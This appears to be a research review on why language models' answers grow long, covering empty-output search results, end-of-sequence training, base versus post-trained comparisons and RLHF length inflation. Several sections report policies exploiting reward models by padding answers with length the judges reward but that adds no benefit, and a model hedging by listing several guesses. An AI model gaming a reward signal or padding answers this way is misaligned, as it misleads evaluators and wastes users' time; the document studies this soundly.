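If an empty output can be the most probable one because many good answers split the probability among them, the problem should get worse as a task allows more good answers. Riley and Chiang (2022), in *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition*, tested this with translated TED talks. They cut every source sentence to a fixed percentage of its length, from 100% down to 0% in ten-point steps, but kept the full human translations as targets. A model given only the first tenth of a sentence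 has to invent the rest, so many outputs are acceptable. They trained a separate model with the same architecture at each level.

Output length depended more on the decoding method when the model was given less of the source sentence. Large beams made outputs far too short, while greedy decoding made them far too long and full of repetition. Given 10% of a sentence about a child born in New Delhi, a model using a beam of 4 produced "a child" eight times in a row. But when Riley and Chiang drew 1,000 samples for each test sentence, the average length stayed close to that of the human translations, however much of the source the model was given. The samples were also no more repetitive than human text, though they were often less fluent.

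*Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) had earlier reached a similar conclusion for ordinary translation. It found that translation models match the statistics of their data well on average, and that searching for the most probable output introduces some of the length bias.

Length therefore depends on decoding as well as on the weights. Likelihood training doesn't generally favor long or short text, though a model that matches the length of its training examples can still write too much for the task. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025), a paper on image captioning, cites research in which models fine-tuned on long captions often kept writing after covering everything relevant.

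### Whether the model is at fault

Stahlberg and Byrne saw the empty translations as a serious modelling error. Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model could assign its highest probability to an empty translation, because training data contain errors. Suppose a scientific paper has 2^100 equally good abstracts, and one training example in a trillion is one of ten bad outputs, such as a blank. Each bad output then has a probability of one in ten trillion, far higher than that of any single good abstract. If a model learned these frequencies exactly, the bad outputs would be its most probable ones, but sampling would almost never produce them.

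Yoshida and colleagues' measurements fit this account. In their Chinese-to-English model, the probability of an empty translation fell as source sentences got longer, as it should, but too slowly to offset the growing number of possible translations. This doesn't show that the models were free of error, and they don't claim that it does.

Label smoothing, a training technique that reserves a little of the target probability for wrong tokens, also contributes to the effect. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) found that label smoothing increased the share of empty translations in all four translation directions tested, mainly because it slightly lowered the probability of each token in a normal translation, and these reductions add up over a sentence. *Smoothing and Shrinking the Sparse Seq2Seq Search Space* (2021) points out that Stahlberg and Byrne's settings implied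 that they used label smoothing, so their 51.8% might have been lower without it. Riley and Chiang found that smoothing had almost no effect on the length of beam-search outputs, but beam search often misses the empty string even when it is the most probable output.

### When base language models stop

The translation result carries over to base language models, but only for the most probable output. Yoshida and colleagues ran an exact search on LLaMA-7B, a base model, with 1,000 instructions, and the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of them. Most of the exceptions were requests for a fact with a single answer, where one short response can hold much of the probability. The figures were 16% and 7.7% for Alpaca and Guanaco, two assistants made by fine-tuning LLaMA on example answers. The examples always contained a full response, so a drop is expected from models trained to imitate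 them. Yoshida and colleagues couldn't search the largest models available at the time.

Sampled text from newer base models looks quite different. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (Cheng, Tian and Xu, 2026) used the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-12B to generate 100 responses to each of 100 prompts in four kinds of task. Sampling was at temperature 1 from the 100 likeliest tokens, with a limit of 4,000 tokens. Depending on the model and task, between 0.05% and 4.32% of responses reached the limit, so base models do stop, but not always where a user would want. Some treated an instruction as the start of a document and added a single sentence. When a coding prompt ended with the marker that closes a code block, the response was often empty, probably because the document looked finished. When the prompt included worked examples, the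 models tended to continue with more questions and answers of their own.

These lengths make sense for a model that predicts where documents end. An assistant needs to predict where an answer ends, and a small change can be enough to make a model do that. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes a few handwritten rules that adjust a base model's scores for the next token, one of which raises the probability of the end-of-sequence token.

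A test at the Chinese company Baidu shows how much a model's score can depend on the end-of-sequence token. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) continued the pretraining of a base model on 200 billion tokens. The model improved on 15 of 16 benchmarks, but its score on BBH, a set of reasoning problems with strict answer formats, fell from 47.3 to 25.1. The training code had left the end-of-sequence token out of the loss, so the token appeared between documents but the model never learned to predict it. Training on the other tokens would also have tended to lower its probability.

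Li and colleagues repeated the run with the token back in the loss and everything else unchanged, and the BBH score rose to 66.4. They also examined the text that the benchmark's software extracted for scoring on 5,545 of the problems. In both runs, about 69% of these extracts began with the correct answer. Extra text followed 63% of those correct answers in the first run and 0.3% in the second. In the first run, the extra text averaged 394 characters across all the correct answers. About 60% of the additions began with the marker that opens a new web page in the training data, so the model had usually given its answer and then started another document.

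## Base and post-trained models given the same questions

The most direct way to measure how post-training affects answer length is to ask a base model and an assistant made from it the same questions. These comparisons show that post-training changes only a small share of tokens and usually makes answers longer. How much longer depends heavily on how the researchers prompted the base model.

### Ranking an assistant's words under its base model

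Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, compared base and post-trained models token by token. A post-trained model first answered a question by greedy decoding. At each position in the answer, the team gave the base model the question and the answer so far, then checked where the post-trained model's next token ranked among the base model's predictions. They called a position unshifted if the token ranked first, marginal if it ranked second or third, and shifted if it ranked lower.

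They did this for 1,000 questions, 200 of which tested how the models handle harmful requests. The conference version of the paper, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2024), gives the shares for three pairs of models with about 7 billion weights each:

| Base model and assistant | Assistant's training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 and Llama-2-chat | SFT and RLHF | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
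| Llama-2 and Vicuna | SFT | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral and Mistral-Instruct | SFT | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

When someone asked for the smallest breed of dog, the word "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size were at unshifted positions. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic. Some open a polite reply ("Thank", "Hello", "Great"), some begin a refusal or a warning ("sorry", "cannot", "However"), and some start a list ("Here", or the number 1). Another is "Rem", the start of "Remember", which usually introduces a closing reminder.

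Many of these tokens lead the model to write more text. A numeral followed by a full stop starts a list, and "Remember" starts another sentence after the answer is complete. A change at 5% to 8% of positions can therefore greatly affect the length of the answer.

The end-of-sequence token comes first in all three lists of frequently shifted tokens, which means that at many points where an assistant stopped, stopping was not among its base model's three most likely options. This fits the tendency of base models, described earlier, to answer and then start another document or question. Post-training seems to teach models both to stop and to elaborate, which have opposite effects on length. The method can't show which effect is stronger. If the base model would have stopped where the assistant wrote "However", the list records "However" but not the missed stop.

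The high share of unshifted positions also makes the models look more alike than their separate answers would be, because the base model always predicts the next token from the assistant's text rather than its own. With Llama-2-chat, the base model's most likely token differs from the assistant's at 22.3% of positions. If those positions were evenly and independently spread, a base model writing its own answer would depart from the assistant's after four or five tokens on average, and would match it for 20 tokens in a row only about 0.6% of the time.

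The two models differ most at the start of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the assistant's chosen token ranks on average among the base model's top five, and the agreement keeps growing as the answer goes on. For example, once an answer contains "1. Solar energy", a base model will readily continue with item 2. Given the beginning of a long answer, the base model would also have written most of the rest.

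Lin and colleagues took their results as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to this hypothesis, post-training mainly teaches a model which format and style to use, while the knowledge comes from pretraining. Length is largely a matter of format and style, so even if the hypothesis is entirely right, it may not explain why post-training makes answers long.

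### The same comparison on newer models

*Nudging* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) repeated the analysis on Llama-2-70B, Gemma-2-27B and OLMo-7B and found that base models tend to be uncertain where their predictions differ from those of their post-trained versions. Positions where the base model's most likely token had a probability below 50% made up only 11% of the total but included more than 80% of the shifted positions.

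They then used this to build a hybrid in which a large base model wrote the answer, and a much smaller assistant supplied the next word whenever the base model's top probability fell below 30% or 40%. The assistant contributed about a tenth of the tokens. Each time it supplied a word, it also drafted a few tokens ahead, and if the draft reached an end-of-sequence token, the answer ended there. On 11 benchmarks, the base version of Gemma-2-27B averaged 12.4%, the small assistant 55.7% and the hybrid 70.3%, compared with 74.4% for the assistant version of Gemma-2-27B.

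These scores measure correctness, not length. But the experiment is stronger evidence than a comparison of rankings, because it changes the tokens and observes the effect. Changing a tenth of the words and controlling when the answer stopped was enough to make a base model perform nearly as well as an assistant.

Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team made a similar comparison for RLVR in *Sparse but Critical* (2026). The main tests used Qwen2.5-32B, and further tests included Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, both from 2025. The team measured how far the base and RLVR-trained models' next-token probabilities diverged, rather than comparing ranks. The divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions with one RLVR method, DAPO, and at more than 98% with a more conservative one, SimpleRL. It was largest at the start of an answer and rose slightly towards the end, which the team links to answer formats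 and stopping.

The team also swapped tokens between the models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The Qwen base model solved about 8% of the 2024 problems. When the DAPO model chose the tokens at positions where the two diverged strongly, the score rose above 44%, although only 7.8% of the tokens changed, or about 280 per answer. In the opposite test, the DAPO model wrote the answer and the base model chose the tokens at such positions. This changed about 173 tokens per answer, or 10.1%, and lowered the score to about 8%.

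These figures also give a rough idea of length. If 280 tokens are 7.8% of an answer, the answer has about 3,600 tokens, and if 173 tokens are 10.1%, it has about 1,700. The 2025 problems give nearly the same lengths, about 3,600 and 1,800. So the answers seem to have been about twice as long when the DAPO model made the contested choices. (The percentages are averages over many answers, so dividing by them is only approximate.)

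The main finding from 2023, that post-training changes a small share of token positions, therefore holds for at least some newer models and for a kind of training that was not yet common then. But the newer tests measure correctness and quality, not length. The most detailed comparisons of the length of everyday answers still use 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, which are small and old by current standards.

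### Several short answers in one long one

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, asked what the extra text in an assistant's answers contains. They gave Llama-2-7B and its chat version 434 short questions on disputed topics, such as whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark, and 50 open-ended requests for information or advice. They sampled five answers per question from each model.

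The chat model's five answers resembled each other much more than the base model's did. On the disputed questions, two answers from the chat model shared 36% of their distinct words on average, compared with 17% for the base model. Lake and colleagues found that much of the variety now appeared within individual answers rather than between them, whereas earlier researchers had treated this kind of increase in similarity as a loss of diversity. Most of the base model's answers said either yes or no, while the chat model much more often presented both sides.

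They also used GPT-4 to judge whether the chat model's answer covered everything in a given base answer. The missing content was mostly of little use. One base answer, for example, was a block of computer-readable data. In the terms of the paper's title, the base model showed "distributional" pluralism, giving different views in different answers, and the chat model showed "Overton" pluralism, giving the reasonable views together in one answer.

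Some of the added length is therefore useful. A person would have to ask the base model a disputed question several times to get the range of views that the post-trained model gives in one answer. "Yes" may not be a sufficient answer to such a question, so a longer reply isn't necessarily verbose.

Combining content from several base-model answers can't easily account for all of the increase, though. On the disputed questions, the base model averaged 37 words without examples to follow, and the chat model averaged 410. Even without removing repetition, five base-model answers would total 185 words, and it would take about 11 to match one chat-model answer. The rest may be explanation, structure and politeness, or points that the base model would have raised in further samples. Lake and colleagues did not measure how many of the added words came from each source.

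### How the prompt sets a base model's length

The figure of 37 words depends partly on the prompt. Base models often continue a bare question with something other than an answer, so researchers usually put a few example questions and answers in the prompt, but the model then also imitates the length of the examples.

Lin and colleagues tried several kinds of prompt on one base model, Llama-2-7B. In the plain examples, a request for common types of renewable energy got a bare list of five. In the elaborate version, the same request got a greeting, five numbered paragraphs, a closing paragraph and an offer to answer more questions. The elaborate prompt also told the model to "provide detailed information". The average lengths over the test questions were:

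| Model and prompt | Words per answer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, plain examples | 87 |
| Llama-2-7B, examples retrieved to suit each question | 157 |
| Llama-2-7B, no examples | 162 |
| Llama-2-7B, eight elaborate examples | 179 |
| Llama-2-7B, three elaborate examples | 200 |
| Vicuna-7B | 185 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 247 |

The chat model's answers were 2.8 times as long as the base model's when the base model was given plain examples, but only 23% longer when it was given three elaborate ones. Neither figure is more correct. Lin and colleagues wrote the elaborate examples to resemble answers from ChatGPT and similar assistants, so the base model's 200 words partly reflect the length of a post-trained model's answers.

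Lake and colleagues found an even wider range. They used the same three example questions with human-written answers and then with the chat model's own answers, which are roughly twice as long. A third version used the chat model's answers to questions similar to the one being asked.

| Model and prompt | Disputed questions (words) | Open-ended questions (words) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, no examples | 37 | 134 |
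| Llama-2-7B, human-written answers | 201 | 268 |
| Llama-2-7B, chat model's answers | 270 | 395 |
| Llama-2-7B, chat model's answers to similar questions | 321 | 422 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 410 | 563 |

On the disputed questions, one could report that post-training made answers 11 times as long or 28% longer. The researchers cut off all outputs at 768 tokens, which may have lowered the chat model's averages.

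Whether Mistral-7B's answers got longer or shorter after post-training depends on how the base model was prompted. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, Mistral-Instruct averaged 155 words, and the base model averaged 186 with three elaborate examples. Lake and colleagues used a later version of Mistral-Instruct, which averaged 178 words on the disputed questions. The base model averaged 103 words without examples, 186 with three human-written example answers, and 236 with Mistral-Instruct's answers to the same three example questions.

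If the prompt has no examples, the length of the base model's answers depends on the wording of the template, so this measurement isn't neutral either. A fairer test would give both models the same example answers, at several lengths, and compare how each responds, but the results would still depend on how well the models imitate examples as well as how long they tend to write.

The base model's answers got shorter with plain examples and longer with elaborate ones, without any change to its weights. If a bias towards simplicity made base models strongly resist long text, three examples should not have been enough to raise the average from 37 words to 201. The base model's answers were still shorter than the chat model's, even when it had the chat model's answers to copy. This could reflect some resistance to long text, or just imperfect imitation by a small model.

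Lake and colleagues conclude more broadly that prompting can recover an assistant's behaviour from its base model. Their best match came from a prompt that included similar questions and a summary of the answer the base model was supposed to reproduce. They also counted only the closest of five attempts. On the disputed questions, that attempt shared 31% of its distinct words with the chat model's answer, while two of the chat model's own answers shared 36%. This shows that the base model can write such answers, but not that it would often do so without the hints.

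### Asking large models to be brief

Two other studies look for the causes of long answers mainly in post-trained models. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) tested 31 models on 1,485 benchmark problems. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion weights outperformed models with at least 70 billion by an average of 28.4 percentage points. The large models also wrote more on these problems, averaging 202 tokens compared with 127 for the small models.

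Hakim then gave the 115 problems to three small and four large models under three prompts. One was the usual prompt, one asked for a brief answer (under 50 words for mathematics, for example), and one asked for the answer alone.

| | Usual prompt | Brief answer | Answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models, accuracy | 84.4% | 81.3% | 69.5% |
| Large models, accuracy | 40.2% | 66.5% | 61.7% |
| Large models, median tokens | 197 | 78 | 57 |

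Answering briefly raised the large models' scores by 26.3 points and lowered the small models' scores by 3.1. On the grade-school mathematics problems, the small models went from leading by 13.1 points to trailing by 7.7, and on the science and engineering problems they went from leading by 27.3 to trailing by 15.9. On the reading comprehension problems, their lead barely changed, from 23.5 to 24.3 points.

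The gains probably overstate the benefit of brevity. Hakim chose the 115 problems because large models had done badly on them with the usual prompt, so almost any new prompt would have recovered some of the lost points by chance. The experiment doesn't show what brevity would do on the other 1,370 problems. The two reversals are based on only 24 problems in total.

For the 68 multiple-choice problems, the usual prompt gave the question and the word "Answer", while the brief one included an instruction to reply with the letter and one sentence. The scoring program searched for a letter and marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find one, so some of the improvement may have come from models giving their choice in a form the program could read.

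Hakim suggests that the long answers could plausibly come from RLHF, because human judges may reward thoroughness and larger models may learn more from that reward. The experiment did not test this, and Hakim says that it does not establish why large models need the instruction to be brief. The paper states that verbosity differs more among instruction-tuned models than among base models, but it reports no lengths to support this. It could have reported them for Llama-3-70B, since the 31 models include both its base and instruction-tuned versions.

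One of the four large models in the brevity experiment also appears to have been a base model. Hakim calls it DeepSeek-67B, and the only DeepSeek model of that size in the full list is the base version. It was among the weakest on these problems, with an accuracy of 8% to 35% depending on the subject. RLHF can't explain a base model's failures, which might come from continuing to write after the answer or from not giving one in the expected form.

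### Long answers and uncertainty

A different explanation is that models write more when they don't know the answer. Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024), in *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, call this verbosity compensation and compare it to people's hesitation when they are unsure. They tested 14 models on questions whose correct answers were at most three words long, and told the models to answer as concisely as possible, in a single phrase if they could. They counted any response longer than three tokens as verbose.

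GPT-4o gave verbose responses to 29% of the questions on average and to 50% of those about books and film scripts. Llama-3-70B had the lowest average, at 14%. One model's verbose response to a question about the size of a dataset was "It is very large" instead of the number. Another model, when asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, listed three animals, apparently to improve its chances of including the right one. Other verbose responses repeated the question, or added details or formatting.

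Zhang and colleagues scored each response by the share of the correct answer's words that it contained. This measure should favour longer responses, but concise responses scored about 12 points higher than verbose ones on average, and 20 points higher on questions about research papers. There were exceptions, such as Claude 3 Haiku, whose verbose responses to one set of questions scored 9 points higher than its concise ones.

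The models were also less certain when they wrote more, and their uncertainty rose sharply at around three tokens. Zhang and colleagues propose a mechanism for this. When a model has no clear answer, the probabilities for its first token are spread across many options, and a word that carries little information can become the most likely. A response that begins with such a word usually can't end there, so the model has to continue.

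This mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation. Hard questions could both make a model uncertain and require longer responses, for example because the answer is difficult to put in three words. The responses in the study are also very short, and an extra phrase is very different from the headings, lists and closing offers that assistants add to ordinary replies.

Uncertainty doesn't explain the verbose answers to easy questions either, since the assistants that described Jupiter at length presumably weren't uncertain about which planet is the largest. It may explain why one model writes more on some questions than on others, or why many models write so much in response to an empty or ambiguous prompt. Zhang and colleagues did not compare assistants with their base models, so their results don't show whether post-training strengthened the tendency.

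### Which stage changed the length

Two of the assistants that Lin and colleagues tested were built on Llama-2-7B. Vicuna had only SFT and averaged 185 words, while Llama-2-chat had both SFT and RLHF and averaged 247. The 62-word gap could come from RLHF, from other differences between the assistants, or from a combination of these. Different teams trained them on different example answers, and Lin and colleagues ran each one with the system prompt that its developers recommended.

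The token comparisons have the same problem. Llama-2-chat differs from its base at more positions than Vicuna does, but its 7.8% combines the effects of two training stages. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen team trained one base model separately with SFT and with RLVR, and SFT changed the probabilities at far more positions. This comparison is better controlled, but it concerns mathematics and a different kind of reinforcement learning. It also measures only how many positions changed, and a few changes can have a large effect on length.

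Comparisons of base models with finished assistants support the claim that post-training changes answer length, but they can't show whether the change comes from SFT, preference training or the data used in either.

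## Reinforcement learning with length as the only reward

To separate the effects of preference training from those of SFT, researchers have to measure the same model immediately before and after preference training. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) did this for RLHF with PPO, then changed one part of the process at a time to find which part lengthens answers. Earlier researchers had noticed that answers get longer during RLHF but had mostly dismissed this as a side effect of PPO.

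### Lengths before and after PPO

The team started from versions of Llama-7B that others had fine-tuned on example answers. They trained a separate reward model on each of three preference datasets and then ran PPO, usually for 150 to 200 steps. In the WebGPT data, people compared answers to open-ended questions. The Stack data contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with upvotes determining which answer counts as preferred. In the RLCD data, a language model wrote both answers in each pair, with one prompt designed to produce a worse answer.

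| Dataset | Preference pairs | Average tokens after SFT | Average tokens after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 19,600 | 100 | 230 |
| Stack | 100,000 | 203 | 257 |
| RLCD | 40,000 | 59 | 94 |

Some of the true increases were probably larger. The experiments capped answers at 256 tokens, so an average of 257 on Stack suggests that nearly every answer reached the limit, and several of the published examples stop mid-sentence. On RLCD, answers after PPO were about twice as long as the average answer in the preference data (45 tokens), so the reward model was scoring many answers much longer than its typical training examples.

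### Reward gained at equal length

PPO can raise the reward by making answers longer or by making them better at the same length. To separate these effects, Singhal and colleagues grouped the answers by length into buckets 20 tokens wide and measured how much the average reward in each bucket changed after PPO. They averaged these changes, weighting each bucket by the number of answers in it, and called the result the non-length reward gain.

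Suppose short answers earn an average reward of 0 and long ones 1, both before and after training, and PPO raises the share of long answers from 10% to 90%. The average reward rises from 0.1 to 0.9, but answers of any given length score no better than before, so the non-length gain is zero.

On WebGPT, the reward rose by 0.82, but only 2% of that gain was independent of answer length. The share was 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack.

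The 2% figure is unreliable because answer lengths before and after PPO hardly overlapped on WebGPT, and few buckets held many answers from both. When the team tripled the weight of the KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure rose to 15%. The figure for Stack may be too high, since the cut-off left answers little room to get longer. The method also counts any improvement that takes extra words as a gain from length. If an answer scores better because it includes one more useful fact, it moves to a longer bucket, and the method attributes the gain to length.

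### Replacing the reward model with a token count

In their best-known experiment, Singhal and colleagues ran PPO without a reward model. They gave each answer y the reward

R(y) = 1 − | length(y)/L − 1 |,

where L is a target length of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. Below the target, the reward is just the fraction of L that the answer reaches, so a 78-token answer to a WebGPT question earns 0.5. Above the target, the reward falls again. Content plays no part, and 156 random tokens would earn full marks.

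They compared the results using AlpacaFarm, which simulates human judges with 12 annotators built on OpenAI models. The table shows how often each method's answers beat the SFT model's, with the average number of tokens in brackets. A score of 50% means no improvement.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Length-only PPO | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
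| Length-only PPO, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

Each win rate comes from 500 prompts and has a margin of error of about four points, so the table shows no real difference between ordinary PPO and length-only PPO. By this measure, using a reward model trained on tens of thousands of comparisons worked no better than rewarding length alone.

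A preference for long answers among the simulated judges does not fully explain these results, as the last row of the table shows. The team drew eight answers to each prompt from the SFT model and kept the longest, which adds length without further training. On Stack, these answers did about as well as the others. On WebGPT and RLCD, they were longer than the answers from length-only PPO but won only about half the time, so training on length must have changed something besides length.

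Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the model from reaching the target length by repeating itself. The SFT model would give repetitive text a very low probability, so the penalty would be large, whereas adding description would incur a smaller one. The RLCD results fit this explanation. Without the penalty, answers overshot the 120-token target by a third and the win rate dropped from 64% to 51%.

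The mathematics of the KL penalty complicates this explanation. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) set out in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the policy that best trades reward against the penalty gives an answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

p_SFT(y | x) · exp( R(x, y)/λ ),

where λ is the weight of the penalty. If R depends only on length, the second factor is the same for all answers of equal length. An ideally trained model would write 120-token answers more often, but its 120-token answers would be no different from the SFT model's. The same is true of picking the longest of eight.

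In theory, then, neither method improves answers of a given length. The win rates could differ because the methods distribute length differently across prompts. The longest of eight samples may often be one in which the model rambled. Or PPO may have stopped far from the ideal solution, after strengthening a general tendency to explain things. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities.

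The experiment offers some evidence on whether networks are biased against long text. With the KL penalty, answers on WebGPT and RLCD stayed below their target lengths, and without it they exceeded them. So the main limit on length in these runs was a penalty the researchers had added.

### Changes to PPO

Singhal and colleagues next tried to stop answers from growing while keeping the learned reward models. They made four changes to PPO:

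- **A stronger KL penalty.** They raised its weight from 0.04 to 0.12.
- **Reward scaling.** They subtracted a running average from each reward and divided by a running standard deviation. The division has the same effect on the ideal solution as multiplying the weight of the KL penalty by that standard deviation.
- **A length penalty.** They added (1 − length/N)·σ to the reward, where N was roughly the SFT model's average length and σ was the running standard deviation of the rewards.
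- **Omitting long answers.** They swapped answers more than 24 tokens above N for others from the same batch, so that PPO never reinforced them.

The next table gives average tokens and the win rate against ordinary PPO. "Failed" means that the reward did not rise during training.

| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Ordinary PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
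| Stronger KL penalty | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Omitting long answers | 127, 48% | failed | failed |

Every run that worked still produced longer answers than SFT and earned less reward than ordinary PPO. Length still accounted for a similar share of the reward gain, so the changes slowed PPO down without changing how it increased reward.

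The WebGPT column is the most informative about verbosity. Reward scaling and omitting long answers each removed about 100 of the 130 tokens that PPO had added, and the win rate fell by only one or two points, within the margin of error. The first 30 or so extra tokens seem to have been enough for the judges. The next hundred raised the reward model's score without any detectable benefit, so they are probably verbosity and not just length.

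### Changes to the reward model

The preference data favoured long answers only mildly. Always picking the longer answer would match the recorded preference 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. The reward models relied on length much more heavily. Across eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and reward was between 0.55 and 0.72.

They tried two main ways to weaken this link. Balancing removed pairs from the data until, at every length difference, the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one. Augmentation added pairs in which an answer to the right question, even a rejected one, was ranked above a good answer to a different question. The last two columns give the results of PPO with the resulting reward models, with win rates again measured against ordinary PPO.

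| Dataset and reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Tokens after PPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT, ordinary | 61.5% | 0.72 | 230 | 50% |
| WebGPT, balanced | 52.6% | −0.13 | failed | failed |
| WebGPT, augmented | 62.5% | 0.35 | 139 | 49% |
| Stack, ordinary | 70% | 0.55 | 257 | 50% |
| Stack, balanced | 61.9% | −0.09 | 148 | 57% |
| Stack, augmented | 72.6% | 0.37 | 256 | 58% |
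| RLCD, ordinary | 80% | 0.67 | 94 | 50% |
| RLCD, balanced | 73.1% | 0.62 | 82 | 44% |
| RLCD, augmented | 80% | 0.43 | 112 | 44% |

The balanced Stack data led to the one clear exception in the study. PPO cut the average answer from 203 tokens to 148, and the judges preferred these answers to the much longer ones from ordinary PPO. Reinforcement learning can therefore also shorten answers. On WebGPT, however, balancing left the reward model barely more accurate than chance, and on RLCD the correlation between reward and length hardly changed.

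To see why the bias survived balancing, the team tracked how confidently a reward model ranked each training pair over several rounds of training. For most pairs, the difference between the two scores stayed near zero, which suggests that the model had learned little from them. The confident rankings mostly followed the length rule, and so did the confident mistakes, where the model had usually picked a longer answer that people had rejected. (The reasons a network would pick up length so readily are a separate matter.)

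Singhal and colleagues concluded that reward models were the main source of the growth in length, and a comparison in their appendix supports this. They trained a reward model to prefer harmless answers, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, perhaps because refusals are short. PPO with this reward model did not lengthen answers, although the outputs eventually became strange. PPO alone is therefore not enough to cause growth.

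DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model, also lengthened answers on all three datasets, to 164 tokens on WebGPT, 248 on Stack and 68 on RLCD. In RLHF, the reward model passes on a length bias that may begin in the preference data.

Other teams have controlled length by changing the reward. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023), published the same month, reports that PPO with a modified reward model raised the reward while output length stayed steady. In *ODIN* (2024), Chen and colleagues trained a reward model with two outputs, one tied to length and one kept independent of it, and discarded the length output before reinforcement learning. In *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), a reward model trained to ignore irrelevant features worked better than an ordinary one combined with a length penalty.

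*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) tested whether it matters that the reward model stays fixed. The reward came from a network trained to tell expert answers from a model's own. When the researchers froze this network, its scores correlated strongly with length, and the answers kept growing until their lengths differed from the experts' by about 950 tokens on average. By then the network ranked the model's answers above the experts' more than 90% of the time. When the researchers kept updating the network during training, the gap in length was under 200 tokens. Presumably the updated network learned to associate excessive length with the model's answers and stopped rewarding it.

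### Problems with the evidence

Singhal and colleagues worked with small models. They also trained a larger reward model, with 13 billion weights, but it was only slightly more accurate than the smaller one.

The AI judges are a bigger concern. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* cites a 2024 result for AlpacaEval, a benchmark that also relies on an AI judge. Correcting its scores for length raised their agreement with human votes on a public leaderboard from 0.94 to 0.98, so length must have inflated the uncorrected scores somewhat. The longest-of-eight comparison suggests that this bias can't fully explain why length-only training matched RLHF. But no people judged the answers, so the finding shows only that a particular set of AI judges rated the two methods equally.

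Some of the added text was also useful. On a multiple-choice question about which mixture a magnet can separate, the SFT model wrongly chose paper cups and plastic cups. After PPO, the model correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then explained the choice and ruled out the other options in well over 100 words. Other additions made answers worse. One question was why a single closed eye seems to see nothing, while closing both eyes produces black. The SFT model gave a short, reasonable answer. The PPO model contradicted the question by answering that a single closed eye sees darkness, then wrote about depth perception and the field of view until it reached the token limit.

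A correlation between length and reward isn't proof of bias either. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) describes six AI judges that scored answers against a list of criteria. Among answers to the same question, length and score had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.74, similar to what Singhal and colleagues found. The longer answers tended to be more complete, and the judges were rewarding completeness. Yet models that wrote about 520 characters per answer scored no higher overall than models that wrote about 230. The stronger evidence against the older reward models is therefore their confident mistakes and the hundred extra tokens that brought no benefit on WebGPT, rather than their correlations.

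### Newer models and reward models

The growth in length also occurs with much newer models. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, applied RLHF to two Qwen3 models with reasoning switched off. They used GRPO in place of PPO and a reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2. They also tested a version of GRPO that multiplies each answer's reward by

1 / ( 1 + α · length / average length in the group ).

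The scores below are from Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat prompts graded by an AI judge.

| Model | Before RLHF | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with rescaled reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, score | 66.6 | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, tokens | 1,139 | 2,374 | 1,377 |
| Qwen3-8B, score | 77.2 | 90.6 | 92.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, tokens | 1,171 | 2,343 | 1,178 |

Ordinary GRPO doubled answer length, but the rescaled version scored at least as well with little or no increase in length. On AlpacaEval's length-corrected measure, ordinary GRPO lowered the 4B model's win rate from 40.1% to 33.9%.

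With the α that Li and colleagues used for chat, the length penalty removed only about 0.13% more of the reward from an answer of twice the average length than from an average one. GRPO magnifies such differences when the answers in a group have similar rewards, because it divides by the group's standard deviation. Even so, it is surprising that such a small penalty almost stopped answers from growing. This suggests that the reward for extra length was often small and that answers grew because nothing offset it. Li and colleagues left their reward model unchanged, so the result also weakens the case for fixing only the reward model.

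The same reward model had much less effect on length in another experiment, so the reward model alone doesn't determine how much answers grow. When Lamparth and colleagues used it to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the average answer grew only from 192 tokens to 204. They weighted the KL penalty 20 times as heavily as Li and colleagues did, but the starting model, the prompts and the scaling of the reward also differed, so the cause of the smaller effect isn't clear.

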